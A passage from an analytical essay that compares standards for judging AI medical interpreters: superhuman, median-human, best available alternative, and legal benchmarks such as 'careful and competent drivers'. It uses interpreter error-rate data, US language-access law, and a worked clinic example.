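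At such low error rates, the judges' own mistakes become a problem. A primary care visit has about 113 utterances. If judges wrongly mark just 0.2% of correct utterances as consequential errors, they add about 0.23 false errors to each visit, more than the interpreters actually make. The measured rates would then be about 0.43 for the interpreters and 0.33 for the AI, and the study would need about 470 visits on each side. It would help if a second group of judges checked every error marked as consequential, without knowing whether an interpreter or the AI had made it.

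Even a study of that size would provide little evidence about rare shared faults. To be 95% sure that a fault affects fewer than 1 visit in 1,000, researchers would need to see about 3,000 visits without it. A major software update could make that result outdated, so a clinic would have to keep sampling and scoring the AI's visits for as long as it used the system.

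## Holding AI to the median human

Some people think a superhuman standard is too demanding. In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, Nielsen, a specialist in how people use software, argues that an AI only has to outperform the person who is available, "who will, on average, be an average human". He proposes having judges score the AI's work and the work of people who typically do the same task. The AI passes if its score is higher than the people's average. He accepts that an AI that passes will still make mistakes, some of them fatal. He estimates that AI drivers would have killed 3,006 Americans in a year when human drivers killed 42,939, assuming that a 93% drop in injury claims would carry over to deaths, which he concedes is uncertain.

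Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, adds that the people in such comparisons often don't do very well. He looked at a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 medical questions and doctors' replies from a Reddit forum and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Collins found that the doctors' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. One doctor, for example, answered only no when asked whether arm pain while sneezing was a reason to worry.

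Doctors probably put less effort into replies on a public forum than into appointments in their own clinics, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary appointments. But Collins also makes the broader point that researchers test AI against real people, while in debates about replacing those people we tend to imagine an excellent doctor with a perfect bedside manner. The error-free "qualified interpreter" of US regulations is a similar ideal. Collins's argument is a good reason to measure real interpreters before judging an AI, though it doesn't show that whatever they score is good enough.

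### Four meanings of "average"

An "average human" can be the mean person, the median person, the mean over all the work done, or a competent person. In the 2003 study, the seven visits with ad hoc interpreters had 8, 9, 12, 13, 16, 20 and 49 consequential errors. The 11-year-old interpreted the visit with 49. Suppose each visit is typical of its interpreter, and an AI makes 15 consequential errors per visit.

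| Meaning | Calculation | Errors per visit | Does the AI pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean person | Add up the seven rates and divide by 7 | 18.1 | Yes |
| Median person | Put the seven rates in order and take the fourth | 13 | No |
| Mean over work done, if the child interprets at 1% of visits | 0.01 × 49 + 0.99 × 13 | 13.4 | No |
| Mean over work done, if the child interprets at half of visits | 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 13 | 31 | Yes |
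| Competent person | Choose a limit, for example 10 | 10 | No |

The AI makes fewer errors than the human mean only because one child raises that mean by five errors. Four of the seven interpreters make fewer errors than the AI, so it fails the median-human standard. It would still pass Nielsen's test, which uses a mean.

Most published error rates for interpreters are averages over all the work done. In a rate per 100 utterances, an interpreter who handled 500 utterances counts five times as much as one who handled 100. The medians that Flores published in 2012 appear to be medians across visits rather than across interpreters. Neither kind of figure shows how the median interpreter performs.

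Error rates alone are not enough to set a competent-person baseline, because someone has to decide how good an interpreter needs to be. Most people who do the job may fall short of that standard. With a limit of 10, only two of these seven interpreters would count as competent.

Seven people are also too few to locate a median. The true median of the population lies outside the range from 8 to 49 only if all seven interpreters happen to fall on the same side of it. The chance of that is

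2 × 0.5⁷ = 0.016

so the range from 8 to 49 is a 98% confidence interval, and an AI at 15 could be well above or well below the real median. With 25 interpreters, a 95% interval would run from the eighth best to the eighteenth best.

Nielsen suggests that an AI could also have to beat the human average on several measures at once. If a clinic counts five kinds of error, and skills at avoiding them are unrelated, only 1 interpreter in 32 is in the better half on all five. Real skills overlap, so the true proportion would be higher, but requiring an AI to reach the median on every measure still sets a higher standard than the median interpreter meets.

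### The people behind the median

Nielsen would compare the AI with the people who "typically perform that task". For interpreting, that could mean everyone who ever interprets at a clinic or only the trained staff. Suppose 10 professionals interpret at 800 of a clinic's 1,000 yearly visits, and 200 relatives interpret at one visit each. Suppose also that the AI makes 4 consequential errors per visit, every professional makes 1.4, and every relative makes 5.4. The two human figures are the averages for video professionals and ad hoc interpreters in the California recordings.

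| Baseline | Consequential errors per visit | Does the AI pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Median of everyone who interprets | 5.4 | Yes |
| Mean of everyone who interprets | 5.2 | Yes |
| Mean over all visits | 2.2 | No |
| Median of the professionals | 1.4 | No |

The AI easily beats the median person because nearly everyone who interprets at this clinic is a relative. But if the clinic used the AI at every visit, its patients would face 4,000 consequential errors a year, up from 2,200. A clinic can avoid this by weighting interpreters by the number of visits they handle, or by taking the median of the professionals alone.

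The median of all bilingual people would be even harder to make sense of as a baseline. Many of them have never interpreted for anyone, and some would refuse to do it at a cancer consultation. Nobody appears to have measured how a random sample of them performs in medical visits. That baseline might suit a claim about AI and language ability in general, but it doesn't describe any service a patient could receive.

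Critics of the median-human standard object that the median includes people who shouldn't be doing the task. A few such people have little effect on the median. Without the 11-year-old's visit, the median in the 2003 study falls only from 13 to 12.5, about a tenth as much as the mean. But they distort the median when they are the majority, as the 200 relatives are. Restricting the population to trained interpreters answers the objection, but the AI is then compared with much the same people as under the superhuman standard, though it only has to match the median interpreter.

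### Careful and competent drivers

Lawmakers have dealt with the same objection in rules for self-driving cars, and have generally chosen the competent driver over the average one as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

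The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains how this standard came about. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards: a car as safe as a competent and careful driver, a car as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, and a car safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on how much safer. When the government later proposed the first option, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought the standard was too low for a machine, and others doubted that the cars could meet it.

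In June 2026, the government proposed to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, and no higher. It argues that these drivers are already better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. People at six public workshops were more willing to accept the standard once they understood this.

The argument works for the mean, but not necessarily for the median. In the earlier example, where 10% of drivers cause 60% of accidents, a car that only matched the mean would have more than twice as many accidents as the median driver and be less safe than 90% of drivers. "Careful and competent" could describe nearly all of that 90%, in which case the standard would be close to the median and much stricter than the mean.

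The government has not set a number that would settle this. Respondents suggested, for example, requiring the cars to perform like the safest *y*% of drivers, and a median standard would set *y* at 50. The government replied that trials in Britain are too small to produce enough data, that risk varies between types of road, and that some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision figures would also be available only after the cars were on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

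Officials therefore plan to judge how the cars behave. The driving test agency and the vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and will first apply it to commercial pilot schemes. The draft principles include anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adjusting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding definition, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

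This approach assumes that cars that drive well in tests will have few accidents. The assumption is reasonable for people, whose skills tend to go together, but an AI can do well on most of a test and still have an odd fault that no examiner thought to look for. The Act requires the government to check the cars' actual safety every year, which should reveal some of these faults, though only after the cars are on the road.

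Any comparison with people must also use sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers, driving in comparable places. This principle is sound but hard to follow, since Waymo has found no mileage data for sober drivers even in the United States. An interpreting clinic could apply the same principle more easily, because it can record trained interpreters at work and leave out anyone who hasn't passed its language test.

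The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. Katsianis (2026) reports in *Self-driving Ubers are now live on the streets of London* that Uber and the AI company Wayve have launched rides in self-driving cars with a human safety monitor on board.

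A United Nations forum approved similar rules in June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and can't rely on software that modifies itself as it drives. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules should take effect in about a month. That was too early for the main regulation, No. 185, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

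GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which each manufacturer should explain how it applies the "competent and careful driver" standard. A manufacturer may model a reference driver, as Waymo has done in simulations, or set out the behaviours it expects, and the guidance doesn't treat either method as better. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to meet the standard but have quite different drivers in mind.

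### The reasonable person

Outside such specific rules, courts usually judge harmful mistakes under negligence law. Lawfare, a website on law and security, explains that the usual question is what a "reasonably prudent person" would have done, which a jury ordinarily decides. The reasonable person isn't a statistical average, so even if most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, a jury can still find that a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

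English courts judge professionals by the Bolam test. A doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. This standard also differs from the median, because the support of a responsible minority is enough.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026), drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes expert views on how existing law applies to new technology. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's analysis, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test will probably remain central in medical cases. An AI has no legal personality, so the clinician or hospital answers for its use. What counts as reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation.

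A doctor who used a translation app to discuss chemotherapy could therefore be negligent if no responsible body of doctors would have done so, even if the app makes fewer errors than the median bilingual person. The statement also allows that a doctor might be negligent for not using AI, as when a radiologist ignores an effective tool for finding tumours. As AI interpreters improve, a doctor who relies on a patient's son when a much better app is available could face the same criticism.

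Courts ask whether someone took enough care on a particular occasion, which is hard to ask about an AI. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes comparing injury rates instead. An AI would be negligent if it causes injury more often than everyone who does the same activity, people and AI systems combined. This is a mean over work done. If *h* is the human rate, *a* is the AI's rate and *s* is the share of the work that the AI does, the combined rate is

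(1 − s) × h + s × a

When there is only one AI, its error rate *a* is above the combined rate exactly when it is above the human mean *h*, whatever share of the work the AI does. So the first AI only has to match the human mean. The standard becomes stricter once better systems arrive. Suppose human interpreters make 2 consequential errors per visit and a good AI makes 1. If the good AI handles 10% of visits, the combined rate is about 1.9, and a new AI that makes 1.5 errors per visit would pass. If the good AI handles 80%, the combined rate is about 1.2, and the new AI would fail.

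Diamantis expects this rule to encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those. Whether it does depends on whose work the AI takes over. At the clinic with 10 professionals and 200 relatives, an AI that made 2 errors per visit would do better than the combined rate of 2.2. But if it replaced only the professionals, who make 1.4 errors per visit, patients would be worse off.

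### Errors too rare to affect the median

Nielsen writes that "what matters is the average outcome, not the outliers", though he thinks unusual failures are worth studying to improve the AI. In interpreting, a few outliers may cause most of the harm, and a median can be completely unaffected by them.

If an interpreter makes an average of *r* consequential errors per visit and they occur independently, the chance that a visit has none is e^(−r), which is more than half when *r* is below about 0.69. A professional with 0.2 errors per visit and an AI with 0.6 would therefore both have a median of zero, although the AI makes three times as many errors.

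Ranking interpreters by their own error rates helps only if researchers observe each one for long enough. If the typical interpreter makes a life-threatening error once in 1,000 visits, about 90% of such interpreters would make none in 100 visits, so the median would again be zero. An AI with three times that error rate would also have about a 74% chance of making none. For rare, severe errors, the mean error rate across all the interpreters' visits is a more useful baseline than the median, because pooling the visits makes better use of the data.

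Mean ratings, which Nielsen also suggests, can hide a few very bad renderings, as they could have in the LingualAI trial. A clinic that adopts the median-human standard should therefore set a separate limit on severe errors.

### Patients above and below the median

An AI that exactly matches the median interpreter and replaces all interpreters makes about half of patients worse off, if interpreters handle equal numbers of visits. Suppose an AI that made 13 consequential errors per visit had interpreted at all seven of the ad hoc visits in 2003. Three families would have had fewer errors, three would have had more, and one would have had the same number. The total would still have fallen from 127 to 91, because the three families with fewer errors would have avoided 46, while the three with more would have had 10 extra.

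Most of the gain, 36 of the 46, comes from the 11-year-old's visit. Over the other six visits, the AI would have made 78 errors, the same number as the interpreters. Replacing every interpreter with a median AI therefore helps most when a few interpreters are very bad, and in those cases not using the bad ones would also help.

The patients who lose out may also all belong to one group. An AI can interpret Spanish well and Burmese badly, so a good overall result could hide worse service for Burmese speakers. Under Britain's draft principles for self-driving cars, the cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A clinic could similarly require the AI to meet its baseline in each language.

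Supporters of the median-human standard can reply that the AI doesn't have to replace the better interpreters. If it had taken over only the three worst visits in 2003, the total would have fallen to 81, and no family would have had more errors than before. But doctors' ratings don't show which interpreters are worse than the AI, so someone would first have to score recordings of each interpreter, or at least of each type of interpreter.

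The people who stand to gain most from AI may have no interpreter at all. Nielsen points out that poor or remote places may have no "available humans", and that an AI can serve a small village as easily as a large city. If AI must match the median interpreter elsewhere, these patients could be denied one that falls short of that standard but is much better than guessing.

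## Holding AI to the best available alternative

A patient who would otherwise have no interpreter needs to know whether the visit would go better with an AI than with no interpreter at all. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, proposed a similar standard in *The Best Available Human Standard*, published in One Useful Thing in 2023. He asks whether the best AI available at a given time and place would do better than the best available human who is "actually able to help".

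Mollick's examples come mainly from business. An experienced co-founder is more useful to a new entrepreneur than GPT-4, a leading model at the time, but many people with an idea for a company have no one like that to ask. He was more cautious about health care, which he didn't think the AI of 2023 could provide well or safely. But he pointed out that for many people "the Best Available Human is nobody", and that people were already asking chatbots for medical advice without waiting for guidance. He wanted professionals to find out quickly where AI meets the standard and where it fails.

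The case for the standard is that a clinic can only choose among the options it has. Suppose a relative would make 5 consequential errors at a visit, an AI would make 3, and a professional would make 1. If no professional can come, a clinic that rejects the AI for being worse than a professional leaves the patient with 5 errors instead of 3.

### The best option and the usual one

Mollick compares the AI with the best person able to help, who may not be the person who would do the job. A doctor with access to a telephone interpreting service may still turn to the patient's daughter because she is already in the room. By Mollick's standard, the AI would have to beat the professional interpreter on the telephone, not just the untrained daughter.

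The best available option is always at least as hard to beat as the usual one, and any gap between them is harm the clinic could already prevent. If an AI replaces the daughter and errors fall by half, a vendor can truthfully say that the AI halved them, even though a phone call might have cut them by more.

The same distinction applies to the AI. Google Translate, the app that volunteer clinics mostly use, may not be the best AI available to them. If a clinic approves AI interpreting based on evidence for one system, but its staff use whatever app is already on their phones, the clinic hasn't tested the interpreting its patients will receive.

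An AI can also fail the standard when the only alternative is to go without help. A doctor who knows that she and her patient share no language may order more tests, keep the patient under observation or put off a decision. A fluent mistranslation removes that caution. If a patient names an allergy and an app translates her words as "I have no allergies", the patient may be worse off than with no translation.

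Many visits can also wait. For a routine check-up, the alternative to using an AI interpreter today may be seeing the patient with a professional interpreter next week, so the comparison has to include the harm from a week's delay. A patient with chest pain can't wait a week, so that alternative doesn't apply.

### What doctors use now

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on who interprets for them in primary care. Chen and colleagues surveyed doctors between October 2024 and April 2025 and analysed answers from 230 who had patients with limited English.

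Of these doctors, 50.4% regularly (always or often) used at least one type of professional interpreter, in person, by phone or by video. 53.0% regularly used at least one type of ad hoc interpreter, meaning a bilingual relative, clinician or office worker.

These percentages are shares of doctors, not of visits. They add up to more than 100%, so at least 8 of the 230 doctors regularly used both kinds of interpreter, and the true number could be as high as 116. A doctor with two Spanish-speaking patients counts as much as a doctor with two hundred. A clinic that assumed 53% of its visits involved an ad hoc interpreter could get its baseline badly wrong.

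The figures may be too high or too low even as shares of doctors. Only 35.5% of eligible doctors replied, and some may have overstated their use of professionals because they know they are supposed to use them. But those who replied were older on average than those who didn't, and doctors with more experience used professionals less. 86% of doctors with at most 10 years in practice used them regularly, compared with 30% of those with more than 30 years.

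The type of practice made a large difference too:

| Practice | Regularly used professionals | Regularly used ad hoc interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice | 28% | 67% |
| Large medical group or health maintenance organisation | 68% | 45% |
| Academic medical centre | 64% | 36% |

Chen and colleagues found that logistical problems affected care at least sometimes for 78.3% of the doctors. That figure combines several obstacles, and a shortage of interpreters is only one of them. The paper gives the separate obstacles for doctors who were very confident about making treatment decisions with these patients and for those who were less confident. Adding the two groups together gives these approximate totals:

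| What affected care at least sometimes | Doctors |
|---|---|
| Patients preferred relatives or friends to interpret | 78% |
| Too little time in the visit | 70% |
| Limited access to interpreters in person | 55% |
| Too little time to arrange a professional | 44% |
| Limited access to interpreters by phone | 30% |

About 70% of doctors therefore rarely or never found that limited access to phone interpreters affected care. For many of them, the best available alternative is probably a professional interpreter on the phone, even if they usually ask a relative to interpret. An AI wouldn't necessarily help with the most common logistical problem either, because speaking through an app also takes time.

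Another alternative is for doctors to speak the patient's language themselves. Of the 230 doctors, 91 spoke to some patients in a language other than English, and 22 of those rated their command of it as only fair or poor. A baseline that includes only professional interpreters, relatives and staff would miss these visits, because nobody interprets at them.

The California recordings come closer to measuring the share of visits that used ad hoc interpreters. Nápoles and colleagues recorded visits in the order they occurred and captured about three quarters of the eligible ones on the days they were there. Ad hoc interpreters worked at 5 of the 32 visits, or 16%. With so few visits, the true share at that clinic could have been between about 7% and 32%. The researchers included only visits with a third person interpreting, so we can't tell from the sample how often doctor and patient managed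 without one.

Nápoles and colleagues also cite a 2008 national study in which 97% of doctors had patients who didn't speak English, but only 56% worked in practices with interpreter services. Nearly one in five had been unable to get an interpreter they thought medically necessary in the past year. Video interpreting has since made distance less of a problem. The researchers suggest that patients may have rated video interpreters higher than in-person ones because they waited less for them.

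An average across all languages hides the hardest cases. Professional interpreters are likely to be scarce where few people speak a language, and these are often the languages that AI handles worst. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, says that translation systems do best in languages with plenty of training data and worst in Indigenous and other languages with little. Google Translate's errors in the trial by Feinberg and colleagues, for instance, were mostly in Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. A clinic may therefore need a translation app much more for Burmese than for Spanish, but find that it works well only for Spanish.

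### Averaging over the alternatives

Most clinics use a mixture of interpreters, so the usual alternative is an average:

mixed baseline = (share₁ × error rate₁) + (share₂ × error rate₂) + …

Each term stands for one alternative, such as a professional interpreter by video, a relative, a bilingual nurse or nobody. The shares must add up to 1, and they must be shares of visits if the error rates are per visit, or shares of utterances if the rates are per 100 utterances. Professionals may interpret at the longest visits, so the two kinds of share can differ.

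For the "nobody" term, it is better to count what the doctor and patient needed to tell each other and couldn't than to count errors in what they said. A doctor and patient who exchange twenty words can't make many errors, so counting errors would make having no interpreter look safe. To find what went unsaid, a clinician could, for example, list the points that a visit of that kind should cover.

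The shares should describe only the visits that the AI would take over. If a clinic plans to use the AI at every visit, the AI has to beat the average across all the alternatives. If the clinic plans to use it only when no professional is available, the average should leave professionals out. When professionals make the fewest errors, leaving them out raises the baseline error rate and makes it easier for the AI to pass.

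An AI can therefore pass as a fallback and fail as a general replacement. If professionals handle a share *p* of visits with *h* errors each, and the AI makes *a* errors per visit, then extending it from the fallback visits to all visits changes the average number of errors per visit by

p × (a − h)

This is an increase whenever the AI is worse than the professionals, even if it is much better than everyone else. At the clinic described earlier, an AI that makes 4 errors per visit would nearly double the yearly total if it replaced everyone, but would cut it from 2,200 to 1,920 if it replaced only the relatives.

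The visits without a professional also differ from the rest. They may happen at night, in an emergency or in a rare language, and both the relative and the AI may do worse than their average. Error rates from quiet daytime appointments in Spanish would then be wrong for both in the formula.

### What US law requires

The law sets its own comparator, a qualified interpreter, which federally funded clinics must offer under the regulations for Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health care, including by national origin. According to eCFR, the interpreter's help must be free, accurate and timely, and the clinic can't make patients bring or pay for their own interpreter. Patients may decline the help.

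A clinic that routinely relies on relatives to interpret is therefore usually breaking the rules, and if it uses them as the baseline for an AI, it compares the AI with a service the clinic isn't allowed to provide. In an emergency, though, an untrained adult or even a child may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives. The law thus applies the best-available-alternative standard only during an emergency.

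It is less clear whether the rule on human review covers AI interpreters, because it refers only to "machine translation". *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes machine translation as text-based. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) takes it to include speech as well.

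Under either reading, a clinic can't simply replace an interpreter with an app. If the rule covers speech, a human translator has to check the output whenever accuracy is essential. If it doesn't, the clinic still has to offer a qualified interpreter, which the letter defines as "someone" with certain skills, and that suggests a person. The rules for remote interpreters also require a connection without lags or irregular pauses, which would be a problem for some apps if regulators applied those rules to AI. LingualAI, for example, took nearly ten seconds per message.

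The HHS letter gives one example of acceptable use, an emergency medical technician with no other language help who uses machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter. A human translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. In low-risk situations where the rule requires no human review, providers should warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

Several changes since 2025 have weakened other protections without removing these duties. A presidential order made English the official language in March 2025, but Youdelman and de Kervor explain that it applies only to federal agencies and leaves health providers' duties as they were. The Justice Department then issued guidance on language access, and the National Immigration Law Center responded with *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025).

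A bigger change came in July 2026 under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an older law that also covers people with limited English. HHS ended liability under its Title VI regulations for policies that have a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose. The Department of Justice (2025) had already done the same with its own regulations. Suppose a hospital books interpreters only on weekdays. The policy is the same for everyone, but it mainly hurts patients who don't speak English. To act under Title VI, regulators would now need evidence that the hospital meant to discriminate, though HHS can still use statistical disparities as part of that evidence.

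In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, the National Health Law Program, where Youdelman and de Kervor work, criticised the Justice Department's rule for removing a way to challenge barriers that look neutral on paper. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. But HHS's *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* cites a Title VI regulation about discriminatory effects as the basis for the department's older advice on interpreters, so that advice has probably lost much of its legal support.

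Section 1557's own regulations still included the interpreter requirements in July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of them in October 2025, but HHS (2026) describes the ruling as concerning gender identity. No later change to the interpreter rules appears to have been reported. As of December 2026, a clinic with federal funding therefore still has to offer a qualified interpreter, though regulators have fewer ways to act against clinics that don't.

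A volunteer clinic that takes no federal money may fall outside Section 1557. Such clinics rely heavily on free apps, so AI interpreting may be most common in clinics that these rules don't cover.

### A poor service makes an easy comparator

The most obvious objection to the best-available-alternative standard is that it rewards neglect. If a clinic cancels its phone interpreting contract, more relatives interpret for patients, the mixed baseline gets worse, and an AI that failed last year now passes. A clinic that pays for good interpreters needs a much better AI before it can use one.

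The staff of the California clinic objected to randomly assigning patients to ad hoc interpreters. Nápoles and colleagues explain that video had recently made professional interpreters much easier to get, and that the staff thought ad hoc interpreters could compromise confidentiality and the quality of care. Relatives still interpreted at some of the clinic's visits, but the staff evidently didn't consider this an acceptable standard of care once something better was available.

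Mollick compares the AI with the best person able to help, which answers much of the objection. A clinic that could get a professional by phone has to compare the AI with that professional, even if its doctors never call. Cancelling the contract wouldn't lower the standard, because the clinic could sign it again.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as obtainable, and that depends partly on money. A service that costs more than a small practice earns from the visit is obtainable only in theory. Youdelman and de Kervor report that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and most private insurers don't pay for interpreters. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, reimburses them in only eighteen states when it pays for each service separately. A workable rule might treat a professional interpreter as obtainable if similar clinics routinely get one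 within a stated number of minutes. The private practices in the survey would then have to explain why they do so much worse than the large medical groups.

Supporters of the usual-alternative version can reply that a patient gets no benefit from an interpreter nobody calls. If a doctor will ask the daughter to interpret regardless of the policy, an AI that interprets better than she does would help. This is true for that visit, but the doctor's habit is also a reason to change what the doctor does. A clinic can calculate both baselines, using the usual one to estimate how much harm an AI would prevent now and the obtainable one to decide whether buying the AI is the right remedy.

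The California staff's reasoning also bears on trials of AI. Randomly assigning patients to an app would be hard to defend at a clinic with professional interpreters on call, unless there was good evidence that the app was about as safe. It would be easier to defend for visits where a real search had found no professional interpreter, because the only alternatives would be relatives or nobody. Such a trial would also provide the missing comparison with ad hoc interpreters.

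### Fallbacks that become replacements

A clinic that buys an AI for visits when no interpreter is available can end up using it when one is. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, a US non-profit, warned in its *Public Comment on the Critical Importance of Language Access in Healthcare* that AI can seem an appealing "quick fix" when no interpreter is available for a particular language or time. The council wants federal guidelines on when machine translation is appropriate and when a human is necessary.

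Doctors and managers would both have reasons to let use of the AI spread. Most doctors in the survey were short of time, and opening an app can be quicker than arranging an interpreter. An app is also far cheaper than an interpreter, and clinics that get no reimbursement for interpreters would keep the whole saving.

The benefit can disappear if the AI also replaces a fairly small share of professional visits. At the clinic with 800 professional visits and 200 with relatives, replacing only the relatives avoids 280 errors a year. Each professional visit that the AI takes over adds 2.6 errors. After about 108 such visits, or 13% of the professionals' work, patients as a group are worse off than if the clinic had never bought the AI.

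The long-term effect could be larger. If professionals lose the routine Spanish visits that make up much of their work, some may leave and fewer may train, and the clinic might struggle to find one for a cancer diagnosis. The AI would then have made the best available human worse, and later comparisons would favour the AI. But this prediction about the labour market could be wrong. AI might instead take over calls that nobody was covering and free professionals for the difficult ones.

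A clinic can check whether its own AI is displacing professional interpreters, without waiting for labour-market data, by recording who interprets at each visit for a few months before it introduces the AI and continuing afterwards. If the share of visits with professionals falls, the AI is no longer just a fallback. The clinic could also require staff to log an attempt to reach a professional before they open the app, although in a busy clinic this could easily become a formality.

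### The alternative can improve

A human baseline can become outdated as human performance improves, as it did with video at the California clinic. The survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that many practices could still improve, since doctors in large medical groups were more than twice as likely as those in private practice to use professionals regularly. The groups may differ in their patients and locations as well as their budgets, so the survey can't show that money alone would close the gap.

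Professional interpreters may also offset part of their cost. Youdelman and de Kervor describe a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters during hospital stays reduced readmissions, with an estimated net saving of $161,404 a month per hospital. They also cite a review that found 35 malpractice and negligence cases between 2005 and 2009 in which language barriers played a significant part. Providers had failed to use competent interpreters in 32 of them, and relatives or friends, two of them minors, had interpreted in 12. These counts don't measure how risky each kind of interpreter is, because the total number of visits is unknown, but they do show that relying on a relative's free help can lead to expensive claims.

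Someone who favours better funding could therefore argue that the right comparator is whatever the clinic could buy with the money it would spend on AI. In practice this doesn't raise the standard much, because the AI's running costs would buy very little interpreting. The AI in the LingualAI trial cost three or four cents per ten minutes, so 200 ten-minute visits would cost about $7, roughly the price of one ten-minute call to an interpreter. A real deployment also needs training, checks and perhaps human review, which could cost far more than the app. If the AI needs expensive supervision to be safe, the clinic should ask how many visits with a professional interpreter the same budget would cover.

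AI has also been improving quickly. An AI that does worse than relatives this year may do better than them next year, and by then a new video contract could have made relatives the wrong comparison. A clinic that uses this standard should therefore set an expiry date for its baseline, and measure both the AI and the alternative again on that date or when either changes.

### A right to a qualified interpreter

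Lopez Vera is concerned that routine use of AI interpreting would make a lower standard of care normal for people who don't speak English. Better measurement can't fully answer this objection. She accepts AI as a supplement when no professional is available, and sets aside whether it can be preferable to no interpreting at all. But she considers language access a patient right, and patients with a right to a qualified interpreter don't lose it because AI interprets better than a relative would.

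She gives the example of a patient who describes tightness in the chest with an idiom. The AI translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the doctor puts off further tests. She argues that a professional would have asked what the patient meant and conveyed the urgency. The example is invented, and it compares a flawed AI with a professional doing the job well. Real professionals also change or omit things, as the recordings show, and a patient's son might have said "discomfort" too. But the professional's advantage in the example depends on being able to ask the patient, which tests on recordings leave out.

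Confidentiality is another part of her case. Many translation tools send speech or text to a company's servers, and patients may not know this or what the company does with the data. Trained interpreters have a duty of confidentiality. An AI could make fewer errors than every available human and still expose what a patient said about an abortion or an HIV test.

Human interpreters raise privacy problems too. A daughter who interprets learns everything her mother says. In a small language community, the patient may also know the professional interpreter, and the HHS letter advises clinics in that situation to find someone else. If there is nobody else, some patients might prefer a machine. The choice should be theirs, and they can only make it if the clinic tells them where the machine sends what they say.

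Patients also sometimes refuse the interpreter the law gives them. In the survey, 77.8% of doctors reported that care was affected at least sometimes by patients declining a professional interpreter or preferring a relative or friend. Respecting that choice is different from never offering a professional. A clinic could treat AI similarly, offering a qualified interpreter first and using the app only if the patient still prefers it. The regulations don't expressly provide for this, so the clinic would need legal advice.

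The best reply to the objection from rights is that the patient's right determines what the clinic owes, while the standard is used to find which available option would do the least harm. If a Burmese-speaking patient arrives at 3 a.m. and no interpreter picks up, it is reasonable for the clinic to use an app that works better than gestures, but it has still failed to provide what it owes. It should record the visit as one without a qualified interpreter. If it records the patient's language needs as met, its figures won't show that it needs a Burmese interpreter at night.

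## A worked choice of baseline for a clinic

Suppose a vendor offers a primary care clinic an AI interpreter that makes consequential errors in 2.5% of utterances. Both the clinic and the error rate are invented. Of the 10,000 utterances interpreted at the clinic each month, professionals interpret 8,000 by video, and relatives or untrained staff interpret the other 2,000.

The human error rates come from real data, collected by Nápoles and colleagues. Based on their rounded percentages, professional interpreters made consequential errors in about 0.75% of utterances in person and 1.6% by video, while ad hoc interpreters made them in 4.3%. The reconstructed counts give slightly higher rates, which change some of the results below.

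The clinic first has to check that the vendor's 2.5% includes only errors as serious as those in the California rates. If the vendor's judges also counted mildly significant errors, the comparable rate for video professionals would probably be over 10%, and the AI would have a lower error rate than any of the human groups.

### Three verdicts on the same AI

| Standard | Human side | Human rate | Verdict on the AI |
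|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | Professionals in person | 0.75% | Fails |
| Median-human | The median professional by video | Probably 1.6% or lower | Fails |
| Best available alternative, video service open | Professionals by video | 1.6% | Fails |
| Best available alternative, no professional reachable | Ad hoc interpreters | 4.3% | Passes |

The AI is far from meeting the superhuman standard, because it makes more than three times as many consequential errors as professionals in the room.

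The result against the median human is less certain. The California data don't identify the interpreters, so the average error rate has to stand in for the median. A few bad interpreters usually raise an average, so the median professional's error rate is probably below 1.6%, and the AI would still fail.

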